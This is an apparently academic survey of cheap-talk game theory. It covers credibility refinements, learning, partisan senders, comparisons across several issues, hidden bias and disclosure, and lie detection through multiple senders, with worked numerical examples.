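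Two other justifications slightly relax the assumptions of cheap talk. In one, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver believes whatever she hears. In the other, the sender faces a small penalty for lying. Both assume that messages are numbers with a literal meaning, so "0.4" means that the state is 0.4. As these chances or penalties shrink to zero, the equilibria approach ones that satisfy NITS.

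Both results cover only *monotone* equilibria, in which a sender with a higher state never sends a lower message. With lying costs, the receiver must also never answer a higher message with a lower action. Chen and colleagues report that if non-monotone equilibria are allowed, any equilibrium of the original game, including babbling, can be the limit in a version with honest and credulous players and finitely many states, messages and actions. For lying costs, they don't know whether non-monotone equilibria could lead to a violation of NITS.

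Dilme (2023), in *Robust Information Transmission*, asks which outcomes survive every possible form of small communication cost. Under standard conditions, only outcomes with the maximum number of actions survive, and a single message leads to each action. This result does not require words to have a literal meaning, but it leaves open which word goes with which action.

NITS also requires an obvious lowest sender. Gordon points out that either end of the scale could play that role when the bias is inward, meaning that the sender wants more than the receiver at the bottom of the scale and less at the top. In some of these games, one of the two end senders wants to separate in every equilibrium.

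### Dominance and learning

Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, assume less about language. The players need only agree on an order of messages, such as "low" before "high", and not on each message's exact meaning. Both must respect this order, so the sender never sends a lower message in a higher state, and the receiver never takes a lower action after a higher message.

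Their simplest example has two equally likely states and players with identical interests. Each gets 2 if the receiver's action matches the state and 0 otherwise. If the receiver might reverse the meanings of "low" and "high", an honest sender can get 0, so honesty isn't clearly better than always saying the same word. A shared order rules out that reversal. An honest sender then gets 2 if the receiver follows the messages and an average of 1 if she ignores them, while a sender who always says the same word averages 1 either way. Honesty therefore *weakly dominates* repetition, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. Neither the shared order nor dominance is enough alone. With only the order, babbling is still an equilibrium.

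When interests differ, reaching a prediction takes many rounds of deleting dominated strategies. With a bias of 0.1 and two messages, the sender says "low" for states below some cutoff *t* and "high" above it. The receiver's best answers are *t*/2 and (1 + *t*)/2, so she should never answer "low" with more than 0.5 or "high" with less than 0.5. A sender whose state is below 0.15 should then always say "low", and one whose state is above 0.65 should always say "high". That narrows the range of sensible answers for the receiver, which again narrows the range of possible cutoffs.

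| Round | Possible cutoffs | Answers to "low" | Answers to "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.075 to 0.325 | 0.575 to 0.825 |
| 2 | 0.225 to 0.475 | 0.113 to 0.238 | 0.613 to 0.738 |
| Limit | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Each round halves the range of cutoffs, and only the two-interval equilibrium is left.

Players can also reach the informative equilibrium by trial and error, with each responding to what the other did last. Suppose they start by babbling, with every sender saying "high". Because of the shared order, the receiver must attribute an unexpected "low" to the lowest state, so she would answer it with 0. Senders whose state is below 0.15 prefer 0 to 0.5 and start saying "low". She then raises her answers to 0.075 and 0.575, which raises the cutoff to 0.225, and further rounds move it towards 0.3. Babbling breaks down because senders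 in the lowest states want to separate, as in NITS.

Gordon and colleagues prove that if only one equilibrium outcome satisfies NITS and there are enough messages, this kind of learning reaches it from any starting point. If several satisfy it, the result depends on where the players begin. They also find that a sender with an upward bias ends up using only the highest messages. With three words and a bias of 0.1, the sender would never say "low", and would use "medium" for values below 0.3 and "high" for values above it.

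The dominance argument is more delicate. The order in which one deletes weakly dominated strategies can change which strategies survive. Gordon and colleagues prove that the order doesn't matter for a modified form of dominance, but only conjecture this for the ordinary form. They also acknowledge that repeated deletion predicts behaviour badly in some well-known games. Requiring strategies to respect the shared order is a real restriction too, since a player's best response to an opponent who respects it may violate it.

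Learning doesn't always favour the most informative equilibrium either. In earlier work, Gordon studied which equilibria players return to after a small disturbance. When the bias is inward and symmetric around the middle of the scale, and there is a limit on the number of actions, the stable equilibrium has one action fewer than the maximum.

### When the players share no language

According to *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022), players need a shared language to communicate effectively even when their interests coincide perfectly, though an imperfectly shared language can still be useful.

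People who play repeatedly may be able to develop a shared code. In a second set of experiments, Lai and Lim replaced the words with two meaningless symbols. In most groups, the symbols came to stand for different states, even though senders would have earned more on average if receivers had learned nothing. Lai and Lim then added a third symbol partway through. Among the groups that had developed a code, the new symbol disrupted it less often in the game where full revelation was neologism-proof.

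## Can a sender who always wants the same outcome say anything credible?

A sender with a small constant bias can inform the receiver because he doesn't want to exaggerate too far. A sender who always wants the same outcome, such as an adviser who earns a commission on every dollar invested, has no such limit.

### Why a lone partisan's words change nothing

Suppose that in some equilibrium this adviser uses two messages that lead to different investments. He earns more from the larger investment whatever the project's quality, so he would always send the message that leads to it, which contradicts the assumption that he uses both. Every message he uses must therefore lead to the same investment. If the same amount is best for the investor after every message, it is also best before she hears one, so she invests what she would have invested without him.

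The sender can still reveal information that doesn't change the receiver's decision. If quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, he could honestly report whether it lies in the middle half of the scale or in one of the outer quarters. Her best estimate is 0.5 either way, so her investment doesn't change and the equilibrium isn't informative in the sense used here. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state can always convey something in this weak sense if there are at least three states.

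The proof works because the adviser is never indifferent between two different investments. A sender who ranks the receiver's responses the same way in every state will send different messages only if they all give him the same payoff. When he always wants more of a single quantity, different responses cannot give him equal payoffs. They can if he has several issues to talk about, or if his payoff does not always rise with the receiver's belief.

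### Comparing two issues

Suppose the sender knows the qualities of two products, A and B, which are independent and uniform on 0 to 1. His payoff is the sum of the receiver's estimates of the two qualities, so he wants her to rate both highly. If he tells her nothing, she estimates each at 1/2. He can't credibly say that both are good, because he would say so whatever their qualities.

A sender who wants to maximize the sum of the receiver's quality estimates for two products can credibly say which is better. If the qualities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the higher averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. "A is better than B" therefore moves her estimates to 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, and "B is better than A" does the reverse. The estimates add up to 1 either way, so he gains nothing by lying, and honesty is an equilibrium. The comparison cuts her average squared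 error on each product by a third, from 1/12 to 1/18.

This example is symmetric, but Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010) that the idea also works without symmetry. In one example, a news network knows how serious two political scandals are, and it gains four times as much from raising its audience's estimate of the first as from raising the estimate of the second. Simply saying which scandal is worse would not be credible, because the network would always name the first. Doing so would earn it 4 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 3, while naming the second would earn it only 2.

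A lopsided comparison of the two scandals solves the problem. Their seriousness can be drawn as a point in a square, with a straight line through the centre. The network reports which side of the line the point is on. When the line is the diagonal, the network prefers to send one of the two messages. Half a turn returns the line to the same position but swaps its two sides, so the network then prefers the other message. The difference between the payoffs from the two messages changes continuously as the line turns, so at some angle it must be zero, and the network has no reason to lie.

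If the seriousness of each scandal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the network should play up the second scandal when its seriousness exceeds 0.32 plus 0.36 times that of the first. The audience then estimates the seriousness of the first at 0.44 and the second at 0.74. Otherwise the network plays up the first, and the estimates are 0.56 and 0.26. The network's payoff is 2.5 in both cases. Because the audience knows that the network wants to push the first scandal, playing it up raises the estimate of its seriousness only from 0.50 to 0.56.

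Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that an equilibrium with credible, informative messages exists whenever there are two or more issues. The sender's payoff can be any continuous function of the receiver's estimates, and the issues can follow any joint distribution whose density is positive throughout. The theorem covers a campaign that wants to raise its own candidate's rating and lower a rival's. In equilibrium, any message that improves the public's view of the campaign's candidate must also improve the public's view of the rival.

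If the sender's payoff is a weighted sum of the estimates, he can divide each region repeatedly and so reveal almost everything on all but one dimension. With the two products, the receiver can learn in fine detail how they compare. But her estimate of their combined quality stays at 1 after every message, because the impossibility result still applies to the one quantity the sender cares about.

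### When comparisons help the sender

With a weighted sum, the sender neither gains nor loses by informing the receiver, but a seller often gains. Suppose a buyer will buy at most one of the two products, and the value she places on buying nothing is also uniform on 0 to 1 and known only to her. She buys if her estimate of the better product exceeds that value. Without communication, the chance of a sale is 1/2. If the seller says which product is better, the chance rises to 2/3, and the buyer makes a better choice. Lipnowski and Ravid's results imply that this seller could not do better even with commitment.

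Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that an informative equilibrium never hurts the sender if his payoff is *quasiconvex*, meaning that an average of two sets of estimates is never better for him than the better of the two. The receiver's initial estimates, which she keeps if he is silent, are an average of those she might hold after his messages. All the messages give him the same payoff, so silence can't give him a higher one in any state. A sender with a constant bias, by contrast, sometimes wishes the receiver would ignore him.

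If the sender's payoff is *quasiconcave*, so that an average of two estimates is never worse for him than both, informing the receiver never helps him. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's auction example, communication can lower or raise the expected price, depending on the number of bidders. A seller knows the strengths of an item's two attributes, which bidders weigh differently, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Disclosing which attribute is stronger helps the item reach the bidder who values it most, but spreads the bids apart. In the uniform version, the expected price is 0.5 without communication. With communication, it is 0.44 for two bidders, 0.5 for three and 0.53 for four.

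Wolitzky doubts that informative equilibria are reasonable when they make the sender worse off, since the sender would rather stay silent. Farrell's test for credible new messages supports that doubt. A partisan sender has the same preferences in every state, so the only new message that could be credible is one the sender would want to send in every state, such as "I won't compare them". Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* that such a message breaks an equilibrium only if the equilibrium gives the sender a lower payoff than babbling. The test therefore can't reject babbling in favour of talk that would help the sender.

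With several listeners, a comparison can also leave them worse off. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's jury example, a defence attorney knows how strong the case is on two aspects, and each of two jurors cares about a different one. Each juror votes to convict if they estimate that the case on their aspect is stronger than a private threshold, and conviction requires both votes. With uniform distributions, the probability of conviction is 1/4 without communication and 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 when the attorney says which aspect is weaker. Each juror's expected payoff falls from 1/16 to 1/18. More information would help a juror deciding alone, but here it also changes the other juror's vote.

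Comparisons become less reliable when recommending one alternative is more likely than recommending another to persuade the decision maker to act at all. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che et al. study an adviser and a decision maker who agree on which alternative is best but disagree about when to reject them all. If the adviser always named the best one, some recommendations would be more likely than others to persuade her not to reject everything. He is therefore tempted to make those recommendations even when another alternative is better. When he recommends a less persuasive alternative, she sometimes rejects everything.

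### One issue with two ways to win

A sender with a single issue can also be credible if he benefits when the receiver's belief moves in either direction. Lipnowski and Ravid's example is a broker who earns a fee on every trade, whether the investor buys or sells. Suppose the investor's ideal holding is uniform on 0 to 1, only the broker knows it, and she now holds 0.5. In the equilibrium that is best for both, he tells her whether her ideal is above or below 0.5. Her estimate moves to 0.75 or 0.25, and she trades the same amount either way, so he has no reason to lie.

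The fee discourages her from trading all the way to her new estimate. With a fee of 0.1 in the model's units, she moves to 0.65 or 0.35. The fee doesn't change the broker's information, so she always prefers a lower fee. He earns the most at a fee of 1/8, because a higher fee reduces trade too much.

Lipnowski and Ravid's main example removes the symmetry. A think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, A and B. One is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes A if she thinks the chance that A is good is above 3/4, passes B if she thinks it is below 1/4, and does nothing if it is in between. At exactly 3/4 or 1/4, she is indifferent between doing nothing and passing the reform that is more likely to be good.

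If the think tank valued the two reforms equally, it could simply tell her which was good. Suppose instead that A is worth 2 to the think tank, B 1 and inaction 0. If she believed its advice, it would always recommend A.

The think tank can restore credibility by making its favourite recommendation less reliable. It recommends A whenever A is good and also one third of the time when B is good. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is good after this recommendation is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4. The lawmaker is then indifferent, and she passes A half the time, so recommending A is worth 1 to the think tank on average. It recommends B only when B is good, so she always follows that recommendation, and it is also worth 1 to the think tank. Neither side can gain by deviating.

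The lawmaker benefits only from the recommendation the think tank likes less. In Wolitzky's version, she gains 1/3 from a good reform, loses 1 from a bad one and gets 0 from inaction. After "A", she expects to gain nothing. After "B", which she hears a third of the time, she gains 1/3. Her average payoff is therefore 1/9, compared with 1/3 if the think tank always told the truth.

### The quasiconcave envelope

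Lipnowski and Ravid generalise this construction. Suppose the sender follows any rule for reporting the state, and the receiver believes his messages. If every message gives the sender at least a certain payoff, and that payoff is higher than his babbling payoff, he can get it in an equilibrium, even if the original rule is not an equilibrium. He can make the better messages vaguer until they give him no more than the worst one. He can't raise the worst message's payoff this way, so that payoff limits what he can get. In the example, complete honesty would give the think tank a payoff of 2 or 1, so it can get 1 in an equilibrium.

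With two states, we can find the most the sender can get from cheap talk by plotting the sender's highest possible payoff at each belief the receiver might hold. For the think tank, this payoff is 1 for beliefs up to 1/4, 0 between 1/4 and 3/4, and 2 from 3/4 upwards. For any starting belief, this maximum is the lower of the graph's highest point at or to the left of that belief and its highest point at or to the right.

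Doing this for every starting belief fills in the valleys of the graph and gives its *quasiconcave envelope*. A sender with commitment can also average over messages with different payoffs, which gives the higher *concave envelope*. The table shows the think tank's best payoffs.

| Initial chance that A is good | No communication | Cheap talk | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.13 |
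| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1.93 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With even odds, if the think tank could commit to the same reporting rule, the lawmaker could pass A every time the think tank recommended it. The think tank would then get a payoff of 2 two-thirds of the time and 1 otherwise. Without commitment, it would be tempted to always recommend A, because A would give it the higher payoff.

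The graph also shows why the impossibility result holds for two states. If the sender's payoff never falls as the receiver's belief rises, no point to the left of the starting belief is higher than the payoff at that belief. The graph then has no valleys to fill, so the sender gains nothing from cheap talk.

Lipnowski and Ravid show that the sender usually gets a lower payoff because he must be indifferent among the messages he sends. With finitely many states and actions, for almost every starting belief, either cheap talk gives him his best feasible payoff or he would do strictly better if he could commit in advance to how his messages depend on the state.

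### What if the ties are not exact?

These equilibria require the receiver to know the sender's payoff and the sender to be exactly indifferent between his messages. Wolitzky objects that the sender's choice of message depends on a state he doesn't care about. Even a slight private preference should influence his choice more than the state does. A seller who secretly slightly prefers product A would always call A better.

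According to Steg and colleagues, Diehl and Kuzmics showed in 2021 that no informative equilibrium in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's games survives if the receiver is slightly unsure of the sender's preferences because the sender has small private tastes that vary smoothly. Almost no sender is then exactly indifferent between messages, and the messages reveal tastes rather than qualities.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that comparisons can remain credible when the receiver has more limited doubt about the sender's bias. An informative equilibrium still exists if the sender has fewer possible payoff functions than there are issues to discuss. For example, a salesperson may favour either of two companies but know about three products. Some comparison of the products then leaves both possible kinds of salesperson indifferent about which message to send.

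Steg and colleagues suppose instead that the receiver knows exactly how the sender's payoff depends on the state, and that this dependence is slight. For example, the think tank might value each reform 0.1 more when it is the good one. When B is good, recommending B is worth 1.1, so the lawmaker must pass A 55 percent of the time after "A" to keep the think tank indifferent. When A is good, recommending A is worth 2.1 × 0.55, or about 1.16, and recommending B is worth 1. The think tank therefore prefers to recommend A, and the equilibrium still holds.

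Now suppose the think tank values each reform 0.1 less when that reform is the good one. The lawmaker must then pass A 45 percent of the time to keep the think tank indifferent when B is good. But when A is good, recommending A is then worth only about 0.86 to the think tank, so it would recommend B and the equilibrium no longer holds.

Steg and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in games with two states and finitely many actions. The sender's best cheap-talk payoff always survives a range of arbitrarily small changes to his preferences, but only payoffs he could also get by babbling survive *every* sufficiently small change. They have no proof for three or more states, but found no counterexample.

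### Caring about the state in the right way

Which small changes stop messages from carrying information depends on what Lyu and Suen (2022) call *marginal incentives*. A player's marginal incentive for an action is the payoff from it in one state minus the payoff in the other. In *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, they show that no information passes between two players whose marginal incentives rank the actions in opposite orders.

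To see why, suppose the lawmaker responds differently to the think tank's two recommendations. The think tank must be willing to recommend A when A is good and B when B is good. So switching its recommendation from B to A must be worth at least as much to it when A is good as when B is good. A think tank that values reforms less when they are good has the opposite preference, so it can't inform the lawmaker, however small the difference in value.

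Information can fail to pass in this way even if the two players rank all the actions the same way in one state. Lyu and Suen consider senders whose ranking is the same in both states. Such a sender can be informative for some starting beliefs, but only if his ranking differs from the receiver's in each state. The think tank prefers A to B and B to inaction, while the lawmaker always prefers inaction to the bad reform, so their rankings never match. If the think tank instead preferred inaction to B, its ranking would match hers whenever A was good. It would then always want her to be more confident that A was good, and she could learn nothing useful from it.

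In Lyu and Suen's model, the sender first commits publicly to an investigation and then reports its private result by cheap talk. Plain cheap talk can produce only some of the outcomes possible in this model, so the negative results carry over to it. The positive results are guaranteed to carry over only if the sender's payoff does not depend on the state at all.

### Informative but wasteful

Even when a partisan informs the receiver, both could usually do better. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, call an outcome efficient if no other feasible outcome would make one player better off on average without hurting another. An outcome counts as feasible even if the players' incentives would prevent it. They show that, under mild assumptions, cheap talk by a sender with state-independent payoffs is efficient only if the receiver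 is certain to take the sender's favourite action, so any talk that changes her action is inefficient.

In the equilibrium above, the think tank gets 1 and the lawmaker gets 1/9. If it always told the truth and she always believed it, they would get 1.5 and 1/3. Both would prefer this, but the think tank would then be tempted to recommend A every time. Both do worse because the think tank prefers one reform to the other. If A and B were worth the same to it, it could tell the truth, and both players would get their best possible outcome.

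## What changes when the receiver does not know the sender's bias?

If an investor knows that her adviser earns a commission on every dollar she invests, he can't tell her anything useful about a single project. Often, though, she doesn't know. Suppose she thinks he is a partisan, who earns such a commission, with probability η, and otherwise shares her interests. A partisan then gains some influence because she may take him for an aligned adviser, and an aligned adviser loses some because she may take him for a partisan.

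### Why she believes bad news and discounts good news

The project's quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the investor's loss is the square of her error, as before. The sender knows both the quality and his own type.

In any equilibrium, the partisan sends a message that leads to the highest action any message can produce, whatever the project's quality. Any message that leads to a lower action must therefore come from an aligned sender, so the investor can believe it. The message that leads to the highest action comes from aligned senders with good projects and from partisans with projects of every quality, so she has to discount it.

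In the most informative equilibrium, an aligned sender reports the exact quality if it is below a cutoff, *c*, and sends the top message if it is above. At the cutoff, he must be indifferent between the two. Reporting the quality there leads to the action *c*, which is what he wants, so the top message must also lead to *c*. If it led to a lower action, partisans would claim a quality just below *c* instead.

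The investor's best action after the top message is the average quality of the projects behind it. For that average to equal *c*, the qualities above *c* and those below it must balance. A quality above *c* produces the top message whoever the sender is, and these qualities contribute a total excess of (1 − *c*)²/2. A quality below *c* produces it only if the sender is a partisan, which contributes a total shortfall of η*c*²/2. Setting the two equal gives (1 − *c*)² = η*c*², and therefore

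*c* = 1/(1 + √η).

If half of all advisers are partisans, the cutoff is about 0.586. An honest adviser can tell the investor the exact quality of any project below that cutoff. If the project is better, he can only raise her estimate from 0.5, which it would be without his advice, to 0.586.

The same cut follows from the equilibrium conditions of Le Quement, Rivas and Kawamura (2025), in *Sequential Cheap Talk Consultation and the Optimal Ordering of Experts*. Their model is about a reader who consults several online reviewers in turn, but it also covers a single reviewer. With *N* messages, the aligned sender divides the qualities below some cut *t* into *N* − 1 intervals of equal length. (They are equal because he has no bias.) His indifference at the cut requires

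*N*(1 − η)*t*² − (2*N* − 1)*t* + (*N* − 1) = 0.

With one sender, an equilibrium exists for every *N*, and as *N* grows the solution approaches 1/(1 + √η). Le Quement and colleagues prove that the receiver gains from each additional message, but at η = 0.5 the gains from messages after the second are small.

| Messages | Cut for the top message | Action after the top message | Receiver's expected loss |
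|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.465 | 0.581 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.519 | 0.584 | 0.058 |
| No limit | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.057 |

Even a small chance that the adviser is a partisan limits what honest advisers can communicate. If only 1 percent of advisers are partisans, the cut is 0.909, so honest advisers can't convey differences among the best 9 percent of projects. The cut falls to 0.76 when 10 percent are partisans, and to two thirds at 25 percent. Rare partisans have this effect because all of them send the top message, while few honest advisers have a project good enough to send it, so partisans make up a noticeable share of its senders.

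When the adviser is equally likely to be aligned or partisan and there is no limit on messages, the investor's average loss is 0.024 with an aligned adviser and 0.091 with a partisan one. With no adviser, she would lose 0.083, so the partisan leaves her worse off. She still listens because she can't tell which adviser she has, and listening reduces her loss on average.

### Stock analysts

Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, study investors who read a financial analyst's report without knowing what the analyst stands to gain. They find that any uncertainty about the analyst's incentives prevents him from fully revealing what he knows. Under certain conditions, an analyst whose incentives align with investors' can credibly convey unfavourable information, but never favourable information. If investors fully believed a report of excellent prospects, every analyst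 who wanted a higher share price would issue it.

The conditions matter because a misaligned analyst need not be an outright partisan. In the example above, an analyst with a constant bias *b* behaves exactly like a partisan if *b* is at least as large as the cut *c*, because he then wants an action of *c* or more even when the stock is worthless. With η = 0.5 and a bias of only 0.3, he would instead want an action of 0.3 for a worthless stock and would report a quality of 0.3. Investors could then no longer take that report at face value, so bad news would lose precision too.

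Morgan and Stocken also show that rating categories like brokerages' "buy", "hold" and "sell" can arise in equilibrium without anyone imposing them. Analysts may report in broad categories because investors would not believe more precise reports.

If misaligned analysts' recommendations cluster in the top category, they should be worse than other analysts' in that category and about as good in the others. Wang, a finance researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago, compared analysts whose employers had underwritten the company's shares with analysts who had no such tie. The underwriters' analysts performed worse only in the "Strong Buy" category, and they underperformed by more when there was more uncertainty about the company.

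This fits the model, but it is not a clean case of hidden bias, because a careful investor can find out who underwrote a share issue. An analyst may also recommend a bad stock because he honestly overrates it. Malmendier and Shanthikumar separate deliberate distortion from genuine optimism and find that deliberate distortion is common. It tends to occur alongside the usual indicators of misaligned incentives, but they also detect it where those indicators are absent. Investors who check an analyst's known ties would therefore still have reason to doubt him.

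### When disclosing the bias makes advice worse

One remedy is to make advisers' interests public, as American law does by requiring drug companies to report their payments to doctors. Disclosure helps the receiver when every adviser is either aligned or a partisan. An adviser she knows to be aligned can tell her everything, and one she knows to be a partisan tells her nothing, so her expected loss is η/12. If the bias stays hidden, the payoff formula of Le Quement and colleagues gives a loss of η/(3(1 + √η)²) in the most informative limit, which is larger whenever η is between 0 and 1. When the two types are equally likely, disclosure reduces her loss from 0.057 to 0.042.

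Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find the opposite for many other kinds of bias. Both the expert and the receiver often do better when the receiver can learn about the bias only through cheap talk than when a rule forces the expert to reveal it.

The reason is easiest to see when the receiver knows the size of the bias but not its direction. Suppose the sender wants an action either 0.3 above or 0.3 below the receiver's ideal, with equal probability. If the receiver learned the direction, only babbling would be possible, because 0.3 exceeds the limit of one quarter. If she doesn't learn it, the sender can credibly say "low" or "high". The upward-biased sender says "high" for qualities above 0.2, and the downward-biased sender only for qualities above 0.8. The receiver averages over the two types and chooses 0.34 after "low" and 0.66 after "high". Both types are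 willing to follow this rule because each switches message where his ideal action is 0.5, halfway between the receiver's two actions. The receiver's expected loss falls from 0.083 under babbling to 0.058.

If the sender has a bias of 0.1 and the receiver doesn't know its direction, he can name the action he wants. A request for 0.6 comes either from an upward-biased sender who has seen 0.5 or from a downward-biased one who has seen 0.7. These are equally likely and average 0.6, so the receiver does best to grant the request. This works for any request between 0.1 and 0.9, and senders who want a more extreme action ask for the nearer limit. The receiver's expected loss is about 0.009, compared with 0.031 in the best equilibrium if she knew the direction. The sender's loss falls from 0.041 to 0.003.

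This example depends on the two biases cancelling out. In *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, Li finds that when the direction of the bias is unknown, disclosure never benefits either side, and that the receiver does better when the possible biases are smaller or more evenly balanced. The gain from secrecy also disappears if the biases are too large. In the example, a bias of 0.5 or more rules out informative talk whether or not the receiver knows its direction.

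If all the possible biases point the same way, keeping the bias secret still lets the more biased sender communicate more precisely, as Li and Madarasz point out, but it may leave the less biased sender worse off. Suppose the bias is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. The table gives the receiver's expected loss in the best equilibrium with each sender.

| Sender's bias | Disclosed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
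| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.078 |
| Average | 0.057 | 0.059 |

Here disclosure is slightly better for the receiver, but secrecy can be better if the two biases are closer together. With biases of 1/6 and 1/5, and a 60 percent chance of the larger one, her loss is 0.0556 under secrecy and 0.0559 under disclosure. For a fixed number of messages, her loss rises with the square of a known bias, so she loses less on average with one intermediate bias than with a bias that is sometimes small and sometimes large. Accordingly, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024) note in *Communicating Bias* that Li and Madarasz's result needs a receiver whose payoff is concave enough, meaning that large errors hurt her disproportionately.

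The case for secrecy also changes if the sender has evidence. Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, consider an expert who can stay silent but cannot lie, and who sometimes knows nothing. Suppose his bias is 0.1, he is informed half the time, and quality is uniformly distributed. If the receiver doesn't know the direction of his bias, she responds to silence with 0.5. If she knows he is biased upward, she suspects he is hiding bad news and responds with 0.48. Her suspicion is wrong whenever he is silent because he has nothing to report.

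On the other hand, suspicion can push an informed expert to reveal more. Li and Liu find that disclosing the expert's bias hurts the receiver when the bias is small and the expert is seldom informed, and helps her otherwise. Disclosure therefore helps when the expert is always informed, the reverse of the cheap-talk result, where the sender always knew the state and secrecy was valuable.

Chung and Harbaugh find another reason for transparency. A salesperson recommends one of two products to a customer who may also buy nothing. If the customer knows that he earns more on one product, she partly discounts his recommendation of it. If she only suspects this, a biased salesperson lies more, and an unbiased one has a reason to recommend the other product even when it suits her less, because she is less suspicious of that recommendation.

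### Could the sender announce his own bias?

Disclosure rules need someone to enforce them. A receiver could instead ask the sender about the bias or try to infer it from past advice, although Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, find that people may take consistency itself as a sign of bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues study a receiver who asks the sender about his bias before he learns the state. His bias is either low or high, and his answer is also cheap talk. The two then play an ordinary Crawford-Sobel game in which she treats him as having the bias he announced. She can choose which equilibrium follows each answer, so she could, for instance, reward an admission of high bias by choosing a more informative one.

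With one sender, no such scheme works unless the receiver ignores what the sender later tells her about the state. For example, biases of 1/6 and 1/5 each allow two messages if the receiver knows the bias. The sender's expected losses are as follows.

| Sender's true bias | Announces 1/6 | Announces 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.076 | 0.088 |
| 1/5 | 0.088 | 0.101 |

Both senders prefer to announce the lower bias, 1/6, because a receiver who thinks the sender is less biased corrects less for exaggeration. The receiver could get the more biased sender to tell the truth by ignoring anyone who announces 1/6. But then the less biased sender would lie, because he would lose 0.111 by being honest and only 0.088 by announcing 1/5.

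The proof generalises this. Suppose the receiver follows an announcement of low bias with an equilibrium of *n* intervals and an announcement of high bias with one of *m* intervals. The more biased sender then gains more from passing as less biased than the less biased sender gains from admitting his bias is low. The difference is the square of the gap between the two biases times 2 − 1/*n* − 1/*m*, which is positive unless *n* and *m* are both 1 (babbling). Any change that makes the more biased sender honest about his bias therefore makes the less biased one lie about his.

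Two rival experts can credibly reveal their biases even when a single expert cannot. Suppose each expert announces his bias, again 1/6 or 1/5, and the receiver hires one of them. The expert she doesn't hire gets the same low payoff as a highly biased expert whom she ignores. If the announcements match, she chooses an expert by coin toss and listens to him in the two-interval equilibrium for that bias. If they differ, she hires the expert who announced the lower bias but ignores what he says about the state.

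An expert with high bias who pretends to have low bias now takes a risk. If his rival admits to a high bias, he gets the job but has no influence. Had he been honest, he would have had an even chance of getting the job and being listened to by the receiver. Honesty is an equilibrium for both types if the chance that an expert has the high bias is between 0.61 and 0.81. Below that range, the highly biased expert is too likely to face a less biased rival, against whom he gains by lying. Above it, the less biased expert prefers to pose as highly biased.

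The receiver loses a lot from this honesty because she learns nothing about the state whenever the announcements differ. If the chance of high bias is 0.7, her expected loss is 0.069, compared with 0.057 if she had hired an expert at random without asking about bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues try to avoid this loss by having the receiver commit to a public lottery. When the experts' announcements differ, she hires the more biased expert 65 percent of the time, and she always listens to whomever she hires. In an example with biases of 0.072 and 0.2, they report that she does better than she could without the announcements. But the comparison assumes that at most two messages are possible when biases stay hidden. By their own condition, this holds only if the chance of high bias exceeds about 0.118, but announcements in the example are honest only if that chance is between 0.068 and 0.092.

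At a chance of 0.08, an equilibrium with three messages exists when the biases stay hidden, and only the less biased expert sends the lowest of the three. The receiver's expected loss is about 0.0261, slightly less than the 0.0269 with announcements and the lottery. Competition can make experts honest about their biases, but this example doesn't establish that the receiver gains from it.

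## Do several biased senders reveal more than one?

In the last example, rivalry made two experts honest about their biases, but the receiver still consulted only one of them about the state. Suppose instead that she can consult several senders who have all seen the same state, and that she already knows their biases.

Gilligan and Krehbiel first modelled this problem in 1989, as a theory of legislatures. In their model, a chamber takes advice on one policy question from members who know more than it does and want different outcomes. In the equilibrium they studied, the chamber learns only part of the truth. Battaglini points out in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (1999) that they did not rule out an equilibrium in which it learns everything. Ambrus and Lu credit Krishna and Morgan with first noticing that the chamber can learn everything.

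### Catching a lie by comparing reports

Suppose two senders see a project's quality, a number from 0 to 1, and report it at the same time. If the reports agree, the receiver believes them. If they disagree, she knows someone lied but not who. To keep both senders honest, she only needs to respond to disagreement with an action that neither would have lied to get.

Suppose two senders both see the state, a number from 0 to 1, and one wants an action 0.1 above it while the other wants an action 0.1 below it. If the state is 0.5, the upward-biased sender wants 0.6. Honesty gets him 0.5, so he gains from a lie only if it leads to an action between 0.5 and 0.7. The downward-biased sender gains only if his lie leads to an action between 0.3 and 0.5. When the reports disagree, the receiver can avoid rewarding either possible liar, because the actions that would reward each one span at most 0.2,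 and the two ranges together cover at most 0.4 of the scale. If she always answers disagreement with an action outside both ranges, neither sender gains by lying while the other is honest, and she learns the state exactly.

When both senders are biased upward, the receiver can act on the lower report. Suppose she hears 0.5 and 0.6, and only one sender lied. If the quality is 0.5, the sender who said 0.6 gained nothing by lying, because she would have chosen the same action had he been honest. If the quality is 0.6, the sender who said 0.5 lowered the action when he wanted it higher. This rule works however large the biases are.

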